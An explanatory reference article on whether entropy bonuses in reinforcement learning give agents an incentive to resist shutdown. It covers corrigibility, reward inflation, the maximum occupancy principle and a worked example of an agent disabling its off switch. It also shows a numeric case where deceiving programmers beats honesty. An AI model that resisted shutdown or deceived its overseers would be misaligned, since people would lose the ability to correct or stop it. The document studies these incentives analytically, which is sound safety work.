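# Do entropy bonuses in training give AI systems a reason to resist shutdown?

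## Shutdown, corrigibility and entropy-regularized training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Many reinforcement learning methods add a second term to the reward. The best known is entropy regularization, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. Engineers use it to help the agent explore and to keep it from settling too early on a poor strategy. If the agent collects this bonus at every step while it runs and nothing once it stops, then stopping lowers its total reward, even when the task gives it no reason to continue. AI safety researchers have long worried, on other grounds, about systems that resist being switched off. Whether an entropy bonus adds to that worry depends on how training counts reward.

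### Reward, episodes and termination

At each time step the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The rule by which the agent picks is its policy, written π(a|s): the probability of action a in state s. A policy may put all its probability on one action or spread it over several. The agent's aim, in the formulation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, is to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards scaled down:

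G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The survey also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each next step, so with γ = 0.99 it lasts about 100 steps on average. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99), which is also 100, so a small reward that never stops can add up to a large one.

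The value of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Most of the algorithms relevant here learn to estimate one or both.

Many tasks come in episodes, such as a game, a walk through a maze or a conversation with a chatbot. An episode ends when the agent enters a terminal state, and the learner counts all value after that as zero. The survey also calls this an "absorbing state", meaning a state that leads only to itself and gives no reward. The two are interchangeable for task reward, but a regularizer can make them differ. Here, an absorbing state is therefore one that the agent can never leave but in which time continues and reward may too. For example, a robot without power and a robot locked in a room are both stuck, but the learner keeps adding up value only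 for the locked-in robot.

Engineers also cut long episodes short for convenience, and such a cut need not count as termination. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) explain in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* that when the agent cannot observe the clock, the learner should apply the usual discount at the last step and keep estimating value past the cut. So whether the agent loses any value by stopping depends on what the training code records at the final step, not on whether the machine physically halts.

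### Entropy, temperature and soft value

The entropy of a policy at a state measures how spread out its choices are:

H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

With four equally likely actions, each contributes ¼ × ln 4 to the entropy, for a total of ln 4, or about 1.39. The entropy falls to 0.94 if one action has 70% of the probability and the others have 10% each, and to zero if one action has all of it. The maximum for n actions is ln n. When actions come from a continuous range, such as the torque of a motor, the sum becomes an integral and the entropy can be negative. For example, a uniform distribution has entropy 0.69 over an interval of length 2 and −0.69 over an interval of length ½.

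Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning puts this quantity into the objective. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) has the agent maximize the expected sum of r + αH over all its steps. The weight α is the temperature (some papers write τ). Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, but here it would make the entropy term ten times less important relative to reward. The best policy therefore depends on the ratio of reward to temperature, and a temperature means very little without the scale of the rewards.

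The soft value of a state is the expected discounted sum of task reward plus the regularizer. Two equations define it:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = E[Q(s,a) − α ln π(a|s)]

Here s′ is the next state. The average of −ln π is the entropy, so V(s) is the expected Q plus α times the entropy at s. Q includes the soft value of the next state, so it also includes the entropy the agent will collect there and at every later state. *Maximum Entropy On-Policy Actor-Critic via Entropy Advantage Estimation* (Choe and Kim, 2024) splits the soft value into the ordinary task value and the temperature times the discounted entropy of the whole future trajectory. The survival incentive is the part of the value of continuing that comes from the regularizer and that the agent would lose on termination.

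The soft-optimal policy, which maximizes soft value, picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). If two actions differ in Q by 1, the agent takes the better one almost always at a temperature of 0.1, 73% of the time at 1, and only 52% of the time at 10. Substituting this policy into the equation for V gives V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α). If all n actions have the same Q, this reduces to Q + α ln n, so having n equally good options adds α ln n to the value at that step. As α goes to zero, the objective becomes the ordinary one. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it leads to the soft-optimal policy when the number of actions is finite and the steps are exact. Neural networks only approximate those steps, so a trained agent may not match the soft-optimal policy closely.

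The entropy term came out of inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Many policies fit the same data, and the term gives a way to choose among them (*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). In training, practitioners usually add it to encourage exploration. An agent that becomes confident too early stops trying alternatives, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) recommends an entropy term to keep it from settling on a suboptimal solution. Haarnoja and colleagues add that the policy still gives up on clearly unpromising actions and divides its probability evenly among those that look equally good. Practitioners also use the term to stabilize training, and *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) credits it with a smoother optimization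 problem and less noisy gradients.

Some of these benefits do not require the agent to count future entropy. *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes using the entropy term as an intrinsic reward from using it as a separate cost function. An entropy bonus rewards randomness at each step and is included in the value of future states, as in the equations above. An entropy cost uses the same quantity only to update the policy at the current state, and leaves it out of future value. These names follow Yu and colleagues, who found in a large set of control tasks that the cost alone did as well as the two together, or better. Programmers often write "entropy bonus" for what is called an entropy cost here.

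A close relative is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It charges the agent for departing from a fixed reference policy:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a|s) ln [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]

The penalty is zero when the trained policy matches the reference policy. Language model developers use it to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour while training it on human preferences. For that setting, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the best policy as the reference probability of each answer multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here β acts as the temperature. If the reference policy is uniform over n actions, the divergence equals ln n − H, so penalizing it is equivalent to rewarding entropy and subtracting a constant ln n at every step.

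### The shutdown problem

The safety literature starts from a different kind of agent, one that maximizes the expected value of a utility function, which scores outcomes numerically. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) observe that under almost any such function, the agent can score higher by continuing to operate, so it has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. This holds even if the agent figures out that its programmers intended a different goal, because it judges the correction by its current goal. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such an agent at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably assists them. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability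 to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

To make this tractable, they reduce it to an agent with a shutdown button. Their shutdown problem asks for a utility function that meets five conditions. The agent must have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, but no incentive to prevent the press and none to cause it. It must have an incentive to build successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal task.

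The difficulty is already visible in their smallest model, where the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Everything turns on how much utility the agent gets for shutting down. Take some numbers that are not in the paper. Running on is worth 10, and deceiving the programmers costs 1 but lowers the chance of a press from 50% to 10%. If shutdown is worth 0, honesty has an expected value of 5 and deception 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Deception stays ahead until shutdown is worth 7.75. Set the value of shutdown far above 10, on the other hand, and the agent may gain by provoking the press. (Utility indifference, a design that pays the agent on shutdown what it would have expected from continuing, aims at the balance between the two.)

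In an episodic task where shutdown is the terminal state, the value of shutdown is just the reward received on reaching it. An entropy bonus raises the value of continuing to run. An engineer who chose the temperature to encourage exploration may therefore have unintentionally shifted the balance against shutdown, even if the agent has no goal that survival would serve.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, restates the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. He calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when people want it to. This is a weaker requirement than corrigibility because the agent need not repair the button or accept changes to its design. His theorems cover a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximizers and give conditions under which an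 incentive to tamper with the button leads to tampering. One theorem shows that more patient agents, meaning those that put more weight on later outcomes, will sacrifice more now to influence a later press. An agent with a discount factor near 1 is patient in this sense. Thornley also notes that talk of what an agent "wants" can be shorthand for how it acts, and the argument below relies only on that meaning.

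Soares and colleagues want AI systems to have no bad incentives in the first place, and they reject offsetting such incentives with penalties. They compare that approach to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. By their standard, any incentive to stay on is a defect, however small. A more practical standard is whether the incentive changes what the agent does. This is the better starting point for a side effect of training, because engineers have little reason to give up the benefits of an entropy bonus that never changes a decision about shutdown.

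### The argument and the switch example

Judged by that practical standard, the case that entropy regularization gives AI systems a reason to resist shutdown needs four premises:

1. The regularizer pays the agent while it runs and not afterwards.
2. The payment is large enough to change choices.
3. The payment still has effect when training ends.
4. The learned policy carries the tendency over to interruption by an operator.

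Premise 1 concerns how an algorithm accounts for the entropy bonus, so one can settle it for a given algorithm by reading the equations or the code. Premise 2 is a matter of degree, because a soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability and any incentive shifts the odds a little. The natural threshold is the point at which avoiding shutdown becomes more likely than accepting it. Premise 3 is in doubt whenever engineers lower the temperature during training (annealing), although behavior the agent learned early might outlast the bonus that produced it.

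Small experiments give some support to premises 1 and 2. Choe and Kim trained an agent to reach a goal on a grid in as few moves as possible. When they simply added entropy to the reward, the agent wandered indefinitely at the higher temperatures and acted almost deterministically at the lower ones. Yu and colleagues had already called the underlying effect "reward inflation".

However, that grid had no operator and no switch, and premise 4 is of a different kind. The training code sets when an episode ends, whereas an operator's interruption is an event in the world that the agent may never have met in training. Thornley gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, as an example of an agent whose goals make no difference to whether it shuts down, since it doesn't know that people could turn it off and has no way to stop them. Soares and colleagues likewise expect trouble only from agents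 with enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code.

The following invented example is simple enough to calculate exactly. Both the example and the calculations based on it are original to this reference. The agent chooses once between accepting shutdown and disabling the switch. If it accepts shutdown, it receives a reward R and the episode ends. If it disables the switch, it enters an absorbing state, where it stays forever. At every step there, it has four actions, each of which earns no task reward and returns it to the same state. The discount factor is 0.99. The first step in the absorbing state occurs when the agent would otherwise have received R, so neither branch is discounted by an extra step. The regularizer is an entropy bonus with temperature α unless a comparison requires a different one.

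The agent earns no task reward after disabling the switch, so any gain from disabling it comes from the regularizer. Without a regularizer, any positive R makes accepting shutdown the better choice. The example also favors resisting shutdown in several ways. Disabling the switch carries no penalty and always works, the run never ends, and the agent can act completely at random without harmful consequences. Real tasks are rarely like this, because most actions in them have consequences and a competent policy has to give up much of its entropy to do the job.

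## Which regularizers reward an agent for continuing to run

Premise 1 holds for some regularizers and fails for others. In a few cases, the regularizer instead rewards the agent for ending the episode early. The result depends equally on what the regularizer adds at each step while the agent runs and on what the learner counts after the agent stops.

### Reward inflation

Soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm by Haarnoja and colleagues, learns Q values by moving each estimate a little toward a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted soft value of the next state. If the environment reports that the next state is terminal, the code multiplies that state's value by zero, leaving only the reward. The entropy bonus is part of the next state's value, so it is removed too.

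Yu and colleagues describe an effect they call reward inflation, in which the entropy bonus raises the reward for every step before termination but not after it. They distinguish it from a better-known drawback of entropy bonuses, that an agent has to give up some task reward to stay random. An agent could do that and still finish its episodes on time, whereas reward inflation changes how long an episode the agent prefers. Yu and colleagues say practitioners had largely ignored reward inflation. They add that any bonus the learner generates for itself, such as a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, can have the same effect.

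The bonus adds up in the same way as a constant added to the reward at every step. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 per step adds 0.96 to the discounted total of a 10-step run and 6.3 to that of a 100-step run. If every policy leads to a run of the same length, the constant adds the same amount to each and doesn't affect which policy is best. If the agent can influence the length, the constant rewards longer runs. Task designers sometimes want this effect, for example when they reward a walking robot for each second it stays upright, but with an entropy bonus it is a side effect.

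### The sign of the contribution

In the switch example, both options pay off from the step after the choice, so accepting shutdown is worth 0.99R. With an entropy bonus, an agent that disables the switch and then acts at random collects α ln 4 at every step. At the moment of choice, by this reference's own calculation, that is worth

0.99 × α ln 4 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 137.2α

The entropy bonus for this choice is assigned to the state in which the agent chooses, so it is the same for both options. Disabling the switch is therefore better whenever R is less than about 138.6α.

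The agent collects the full 137.2α only if it can act completely at random without losing task reward. The table below gives the regularizer's contribution to the value of disabling the switch for three ways of acting afterwards. In the current example, all four actions are equally good, so the agent spreads its probability evenly. The other two columns are for a harder version, in which the task penalizes some of the actions.

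| Regularizer | 25% on each action | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | One action only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 137.2α | 93.1α | 0 |
| KL penalty, uniform reference | 0 | −44.1α | −137.2α |
| Entropy cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy bonus and the KL penalty differ by 137.2α in every column. The difference is the constant ln 4 that the KL penalty subtracts at each step, summed over the run. This constant has no effect on behaviour while the length of the run is fixed, so the two regularizers lead to different behaviour only when the agent can choose whether to continue.

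A KL penalty is never negative, so while the agent runs it can only cost the agent something or nothing. The agent can always avoid the cost by copying the reference policy, whether or not that policy is uniform. If the task requires something else, the agent pays at every step, and it has a reason to finish quickly or to accept shutdown. The formula for soft value gives the same result. With a KL penalty, each term of the sum inside the logarithm carries its reference probability as a weight. The weights add up to one, so four equally good actions contribute α ln 1, or zero, instead of α ln 4. (Developers of language models apply KL penalties token by token, which brings complications of its own.)

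Even an entropy bonus can be negative when actions are continuous. Suppose the agent in the absorbing state sets a dial at each step instead of picking one of four actions. Its maximum entropy is the natural logarithm of the width of the dial's range. At that maximum, the bonus adds 68.6α to the value of disabling the switch if the width is 2, adds nothing if it is 1, and subtracts 68.6α if it is ½. In the last case, the agent loses value at every step even when it acts as randomly as the dial allows. It would therefore accept shutdown for no reward, or even for a modest penalty.

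The width of a range depends on the unit of measurement. If a valve turns through half a revolution and the code measures its position in revolutions, the range has width ½ and the contribution is −68.6α. If the code uses degrees, the width is 180 and the contribution is about +514α, even though the valve and its movements are the same. Discrete actions don't have this problem, because renaming them leaves the entropy unchanged.

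Engineers often rescale each action to lie between −1 and 1, so a uniform policy has a positive entropy of ln 2 per action dimension. But a policy narrows as it learns a task that requires precision. For two walking tasks, Yu and colleagues set the target entropy in SAC's automatic temperature adjustment to about −1.609 per dimension, which is the entropy of an even spread over a tenth of the range (ln 0.2). An agent that starts nearly uniform and ends near this target receives a bonus for each step early in training and a penalty for each step later. Yu and colleagues call both the bonus and the penalty "inflation". They warn that when entropy is negative from the start, the agent tends to end the task sooner than it should, even where the best behaviour is to stay alive.

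With an entropy cost, disabling the switch is worth 0 and accepting shutdown is worth 0.99R at any temperature. The cost still affects the policy update for that choice by pulling the two probabilities toward 50% each, so at a high temperature the agent might disable the switch almost half the time. It would never do so more than half the time as long as R is positive, because nothing in the update favors disabling over accepting.

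According to Yu and colleagues, several standard algorithms use entropy only as a cost. They name A3C and A2C (two versions of advantage actor-critic), MPO, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which developers also use to fine-tune language models. In their usual form, these algorithms do not satisfy premise 1. But the same algorithm can be run with a cost or a bonus, so one has to check whether the entropy term enters the targets for the value estimates or only the policy update. In an earlier study that Yu and colleagues mention, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel ran A2C both ways on six Atari games and called the cost "naive" and the bonus "proper".

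Yu and colleagues caution against reading an entropy cost as an entropy bonus that looks one step ahead. A one-step bonus can reward one action more than another because it depends on the state that the action leads to, whereas the cost depends only on the agent's current state. In the switch example, a bonus that counted the next state's entropy and nothing later would still add 0.99 × α ln 4, or 1.37α, to the value of disabling the switch, while the cost would add nothing.

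Yu and colleagues propose two remedies for SAC. SACLite drops the entropy bonus and keeps the entropy cost. SACZero keeps the bonus but subtracts its running average, so that a typical step adds nothing. In the switch example, SACLite would remove the incentive completely, but SACZero might not. Suppose the agent has so far acted with the 70–10–10–10 split, which has an average entropy of 0.94. The absorbing state allows 1.39, and the surplus at each step makes disabling the switch worth 44.1α. If the agent then spent most of its time in that state, the average would rise and the surplus would shrink. SACZero therefore removes the general reward for staying on but still favors states that allow more entropy than average.

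### How the learner represents "off"

In the figures so far, everything after shutdown counts as zero. This is correct for a terminal state, but engineers can model a switched-off agent in other ways.

Suppose the simulation continues after shutdown, with the agent in an absorbing state where its only action is "do nothing". A policy with only one option has zero entropy, so the state adds nothing to R. The incentive to disable the switch is still 137.2α, even though the episode never ends. This qualifies a claim by Yu and colleagues, who expected reward inflation to disappear in tasks without terminal states because every state would then receive the bonus. A small test supported their claim, but the agent in that test had the same range of actions everywhere, including at the goal. Their argument holds only if the states allow about the same entropy.

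The entropy incentive depends on how many actions the learner counts when the agent is off, even if those actions do nothing. Suppose the switched-off agent has four such dummy actions. An engineer could easily set this up by accident, since a policy network usually has the same number of outputs in every state. The agent then collects α ln 4 per step whether it is on or off. Both options gain 137.2α, so the entropy incentive cancels and only R matters. With two dummy actions, half of the incentive to keep running would remain. With sixteen, being off would be worth 274.5α in entropy, and the agent would have a reason to seek shutdown.

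Time limits work differently because the learner can still estimate value past the cutoff. If the code treats shutdown like a time limit, the learner adds to R the estimated soft value of the state in which the run stopped. This credits the agent with the entropy it would have collected, so it loses nothing by stopping. If the network values that state as one with four free actions and no end, the credit is 137.2α and the incentive to keep running cancels. Utility indifference is designed to achieve a similar balance.

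The balance is less dependable when it comes from a time limit. If every run that reaches a certain state stops there, the learner has no data about what would have come next. Its estimate for that state then depends on how the network generalizes from similar states, and no later experience corrects it. The estimate could be too low, which would leave part of the incentive to keep running in place, or too high, which would make shutdown attractive.

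If an agent can see the clock, the deadline is part of its state and the learner can treat it as a real ending. The gain from disabling the switch then depends on how much time is left. If disabling it gave the agent only 50 more steps before a deadline it could not move, the entropy bonus would be worth 54.2α instead of 137.2α.

### The maximum occupancy principle

The survival incentive is easiest to study when the agent has no task at all. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose such an agent as a model of natural behaviour. In their view, animals don't move around in order to find food. They look for food in order to keep moving, and their real aim is to take as many different paths through actions and states as possible. The return from a path under this maximum occupancy principle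 is

R(τ) = −Σ γᵗ ln[π(aₜ|sₜ)^α p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)^β]

Here p is the probability with which the environment produces the next state. The agent scores highly when it takes an improbable action and an improbable change of state follows. On average, this comes to

V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ)]

The α term is the standard entropy bonus, and the β term rewards unpredictability in what the environment does next. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, the negative logarithm is the only smooth measure that gives rarer paths more credit and adds up correctly over successive steps.

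In most of their experiments β is zero, which makes the objective the same as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with a task reward of zero everywhere. The switch example with R = 0 is a small case of this objective. Both the value of disabling the switch and the temperature are then proportional to α, so α cancels out, and the odds in favor of disabling are e^137.2 to 1 at any temperature above zero. For an agent of this kind, only a competing task reward could make the temperature affect the decision.

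In this framework, death is an absorbing state with a single action, "stay". Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that the value of this state is zero under any policy, because it has no entropy. They conclude that the framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". The agent avoids death because it could no longer vary what it does, not because it values being alive as such.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' main demonstration uses four connected rooms, each five cells by five, with food in one corner of each. The agent can move in eight directions or stay still. It can store up to 100 units of energy, uses one at every step, and gains 10 when it visits food. If its energy reaches zero, it can never act again. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, they calculated the best policy exactly and then simulated it for 50,000 steps at a time.

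The agent explored all four rooms, but when its energy ran low, it went to the food with little or no randomness. A random walker in the same arena died before seeing much of it, so moving at random does not by itself explain the agent's survival. The agent acts less randomly when hungry because starving would lose it far more entropy later. With nine actions, entropy is at most ln 9, or about 2.2, per step, and at most about 220 over the whole discounted future. By taking five forced steps toward food, the agent gives up at most 11, while by starving it would lose nearly all the rest. An entropy bonus can therefore produce purposeful, almost deterministic behaviour that lets the agent act randomly later.

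A third agent received a reward for every step it stayed alive, and it spent most of its time near one food source. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made this agent act at random 45% of the time so that it would live about as long as the entropy-seeking one. The comparison can therefore show how much the agents' movement varied, but not which objective produces the stronger drive to survive.

Another experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues comes closer to interruption by an outsider. The agent is a mouse, and a cat that catches it ends its activity permanently. The mouse often lures the cat into a chase around an obstacle, which leaves the food unguarded. It keeps its distance from the cat when it has plenty of energy and takes more risks when it is close to starving. An entropy bonus alone produces this policy for handling something that could stop the agent. However, they computed the policy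 from a complete model that included the cat's position and how it moves. The experiment therefore shows the best policy for an agent that already knows about the threat, but not that an agent would discover the threat in training.

They did use a learning algorithm, SAC, to train a simulated four-legged robot with no task reward. The robot learned to stay on its feet and walk around, sometimes jumping and spinning. The only outside conditions were that the run ended if the torso touched the ground or rose too high. This is good evidence for premise 1 in an algorithm that engineers use, although the result also depended on the units. In the standard version of this simulation, the robot has eight motors whose commands range from −1 to 1, which allows an entropy of up to 8 ln 2, or about 5.5 per step. If the commands had ranged from −¼ to ¼ and the code had measured entropy on that scale,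 the maximum would have been about −5.5 per step, so the same objective would have rewarded the robot for falling over as soon as possible.

In a supplement, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reintroduced a task in the four rooms by giving the agent a reward of 1 for being at a food source, and they varied the temperature. At low temperatures the agent ate often, like an ordinary reward-seeking agent. At high temperatures it seldom ate and behaved like the agent with no task. They then removed the food reward and varied how much energy the agent could store. The agent ate less often as its storage capacity increased, much as it had when the temperature increased.

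Given this similarity, an observer could not tell from the eating rate alone whether an agent eats for the reward or to keep going. The temperature sweep is limited evidence about shutdown because eating both earns the reward and keeps the agent alive, so the agent never has to choose between its task and its survival. The switch example forces that choice, because the agent can get R only if it stops.

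Later work treats death the same way. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, study an agent that must work out which of two food sources is full. At zero energy the agent has only one action, and they also set the value of that state to zero because the episode has ended. For an entropy bonus, these two conventions give the same value. The agent moves back and forth between the food sources, depending on its energy and its beliefs.

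Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compare agents that follow the maximum occupancy principle with agents based on active inference, a theory in which an agent seeks out the observations it prefers and tries to reduce its uncertainty. The active inference agents avoid starvation because their designers gave zero energy a low preference, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote note that this value governs how cautious the agents are. Designers choose the value of the terminal state in both approaches. The preference for survival is explicit in active inference, while under the maximum occupancy principle it follows from the number of actions that the designers allow a dead agent.

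The preference disappears when every option leads to an absorbing state with only one action. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) applies the principle, with both weights equal to one, to an agent that can either read an unknown bit or trigger a random event. Both choices lead straight to such states. No further entropy is available there, so all later reward is zero and only the randomness of the first step counts. The agent picks the random event two times out of three.

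Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects to modelling death as a state without entropy. He argues that physically, a dying organism loses the boundary between itself and its surroundings, and the entropy of the whole system rises, so death "ought to be *attractive*" to an agent that simply maximizes entropy. Death is unattractive in the experiments only because the designers separated the agent from its environment in advance and counted the agent's actions.

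This objection seems weaker against the experiments than it sounds, because most of them set β to zero and so count only the entropy of actions, and a dead agent takes none. The objection has more force when β is positive, because the entropy of states then counts too. If the description of the state includes other people, the weather or anything else that changes at random, being off has entropy of its own. State entropy then favors survival only to the extent that a running agent could make the world less predictable than it would be anyway. Kiefer's more general point, that an agent resists or welcomes its end depending on how the designers describe that end to the learner, applies directly to AI systems. Giving a switched-off machine sixteen dummy actions, for example, is a small, artificial version of the attractive death he describes.

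### Absolute and relative entropy

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also replaced the entropy bonus with a KL penalty, still giving the agent no task. They call these absolute and relative entropy. The reference policy is uniform over the actions available in each state. As before, the penalty amounts to subtracting the logarithm of the number of actions from the entropy, but the number of actions now differs between states. The agent gets the best possible score at any step, zero, by choosing evenly among its available actions. With nine actions, the entropy and the subtracted term are then both ln 9, and with one action, both are zero. A dead agent, which has only one action, therefore scores as well as a living one can. In the four-room arena, the agent with the KL penalty behaved like a random walker and died very quickly.

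The subtracted logarithm, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as penalizing states with many actions, only removes the advantage of those states for an agent that chooses evenly among its actions. It penalizes them if the agent has to concentrate on a few of the actions, as most agents with a task do.

Their supplement describes one way the incentive can return. The reference policy could be uniform over the same fixed set of actions in every state, even where some of them are impossible. A switched-off agent has only one available action, so it departs from the reference at every step. With four actions in the reference, the penalty is α ln 4 per step. In the switch example, the penalties add up to 137.2α if the agent is off and zero if it keeps running, which is the same gap as with an entropy bonus.

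Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues find this arrangement hard to justify because the reference policy assigns probability to actions the agent cannot take. It could still arise from an ordinary programming shortcut, if an engineer blocks the agent's actions after shutdown but leaves the reference policy unchanged. Keeping the incentive from returning this way requires either ending the penalty at shutdown or limiting the reference policy to the actions that remain.

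## How large the survival incentive is against task reward

Premise 2 requires the entropy bonus to be large enough to change what the agent chooses. For a soft-optimal agent, this depends on how much entropy it would collect by continuing and how much task reward it would give up, with the reward measured in units of the temperature.

### The log-odds of disabling the switch

A soft-optimal agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), so the log-odds between two actions (the logarithm of their odds) are the difference in their Q values divided by α. In the switch example, log-odds of zero mean the agent is equally likely to disable the switch and to accept shutdown. Positive log-odds favor disabling, and each increase of 2.3 multiplies the odds of disabling by about ten.

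Disabling the switch is worth 137.2α. From here on, R means the value of the shutdown reward at the moment of choice, with the one step of discounting already taken off. By this reference's own calculation, the log-odds of disabling the switch are then

(137.2α − R)/α = 137.2 − R/α

The temperature α cancels out of the first term because lowering it shrinks the entropy bonus in units of reward but makes the agent proportionally more sensitive to small differences in value. The second term grows as α falls. At a lower temperature, this agent is therefore more likely to accept shutdown, because the task reward has more influence while the effect of future entropy stays the same.

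Suppose R is 2. At a temperature of 0.02, the log-odds are 137.2 − 100 = +37.2, so the agent almost certainly disables the switch. At 0.01, they are 137.2 − 200 = −62.8, so it almost certainly accepts shutdown. The break-even temperature is about 0.0146. The probability of disabling the switch rises from 10% to 90% over a very narrow range, between temperatures of 0.0143 and 0.0148. An engineer who tunes the temperature for good exploration could end up above or below the break-even temperature without noticing.

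For n equally good actions and a discount factor γ, the first term is γ ln n / (1 − γ). The table gives its value for several combinations of n and γ.

| Actions after disabling | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 68.6 | 692 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 137.2 | 1,385 |
| 16 | 25.0 | 274.5 | 2,770 |

The horizon matters far more than the number of actions. Raising the number of actions from 4 to 16 doubles the entropy term, while raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by ten. With four actions and R still at 2, the break-even temperature falls from 0.16 at γ = 0.9 to 0.0014 at γ = 0.999.

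The calculation so far assumes that the agent earns no task reward after disabling the switch. If it could earn a discounted total of V by continuing, without giving up any entropy, the log-odds would be 137.2 − (R − V)/α. With R = 2 and V = 1.9, the break-even temperature falls from 0.0146 to about 0.0007. An entropy bonus much too weak to make an agent abandon a valuable task could therefore still lead it to disable the switch when stopping earns only slightly more task reward than continuing.

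### SimpleChain

These figures assume an agent that already knows the value of both options. Yu and colleagues tested whether a learning agent behaves the same way, using a task called SimpleChain, which has five nodes in a row, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts at node 0 and moves left or right at each step. It receives a reward of −0.05 at each of the first four nodes. The episode ends with a reward of 0 when the agent reaches node 4, or is cut off after 50 steps. The agent chooses each move by picking a number between −1 and 1. Anything below 0.8 means left, so only a tenth of the range moves it towards the end.

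The task reward alone favors finishing as soon as possible. At a temperature of 0.2, though, an agent that chooses uniformly from the range earns an entropy bonus of 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14, per step. After the 0.05 step penalty, it gains about 0.09 per step, which adds up to about 9 over an endless run with γ = 0.99. By this reference's own calculation, going straight to node 4 is worth between −1.4 and −1.5, because the agent has to keep its choices within a range so narrow that the entropy is negative.

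Yu and colleagues trained SAC, SACLite and SACZero with nine random seeds each, using identical settings except for the treatment of entropy. With the temperature fixed at 0.2, SAC made hardly any progress. Its value estimates kept rising as it learned how much entropy it could collect by staying in the chain. SACLite and SACZero learned to finish, and their value estimates stayed close to the task reward they received.

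When SAC was allowed to adjust its own temperature, starting from 0.2, it eventually succeeded every time but needed more training than the other two. Its value estimates rose too high before falling to the correct level. The agent has a reason to stay until the temperature times the entropy drops below 0.05. If it still chooses its actions uniformly at random, that happens at a temperature of about 0.07.

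SimpleChain is also difficult to solve by luck. By this reference's own calculation, an agent that chose uniformly from the range would need about 9,200 steps on average to reach node 4 if nothing cut it off. SAC's failure is still more likely due to the bonus in its value estimates than to poor exploration, because SACLite and SACZero overcame the same difficulty.

Yu and colleagues point out that the effect does not depend on their specific numbers. A temperature of 1 with a cost of 0.1 per step would have the same effect. So would a task with N action dimensions and a cost of 0.05N, because the entropies of independent dimensions add up. The second case matters for robots because a robot with more motors can collect a larger bonus per step at the same temperature.

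SimpleChain is a good model of shutdown in one respect, because the task reward favors ending the episode and SAC learned to avoid ending it. But Yu and colleagues designed it to expose the problem, and the only incentive to finish is a small penalty per step. The result confirms that the entropy bonus can outweigh task reward in a trained agent, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary tasks.

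### Standard benchmarks

Yu and colleagues found almost no effect in some of the standard robot simulations for comparing algorithms. Hopper, Ant and Walker2D reward a simulated robot for moving forward as fast as possible and end the episode when its body or joints leave a permitted range. The learning curves of SAC, SACLite and SACZero nearly coincide on all three. On HalfCheetah, a similar task without early termination, SACZero did better than SAC, but SACLite had no clear advantage.

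However, these tasks were unlikely to expose an unwanted survival incentive. A robot that stays upright keeps earning task reward, so the task already rewards it for avoiding termination, and a bonus for continuing only pushes further in the same direction. In the formula, V is larger than R, so the log-odds favor continuing even without any entropy. The scores therefore don't show that reward inflation is harmless, because nothing in these tasks opposes it.

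Lunar Lander is more informative because the spacecraft earns its reward by coming to rest on a landing pad. Yu and colleagues found that SAC did better on Lunar Lander, and on the walking task BipedalWalker, when the temperature started at 0.1 instead of 1.

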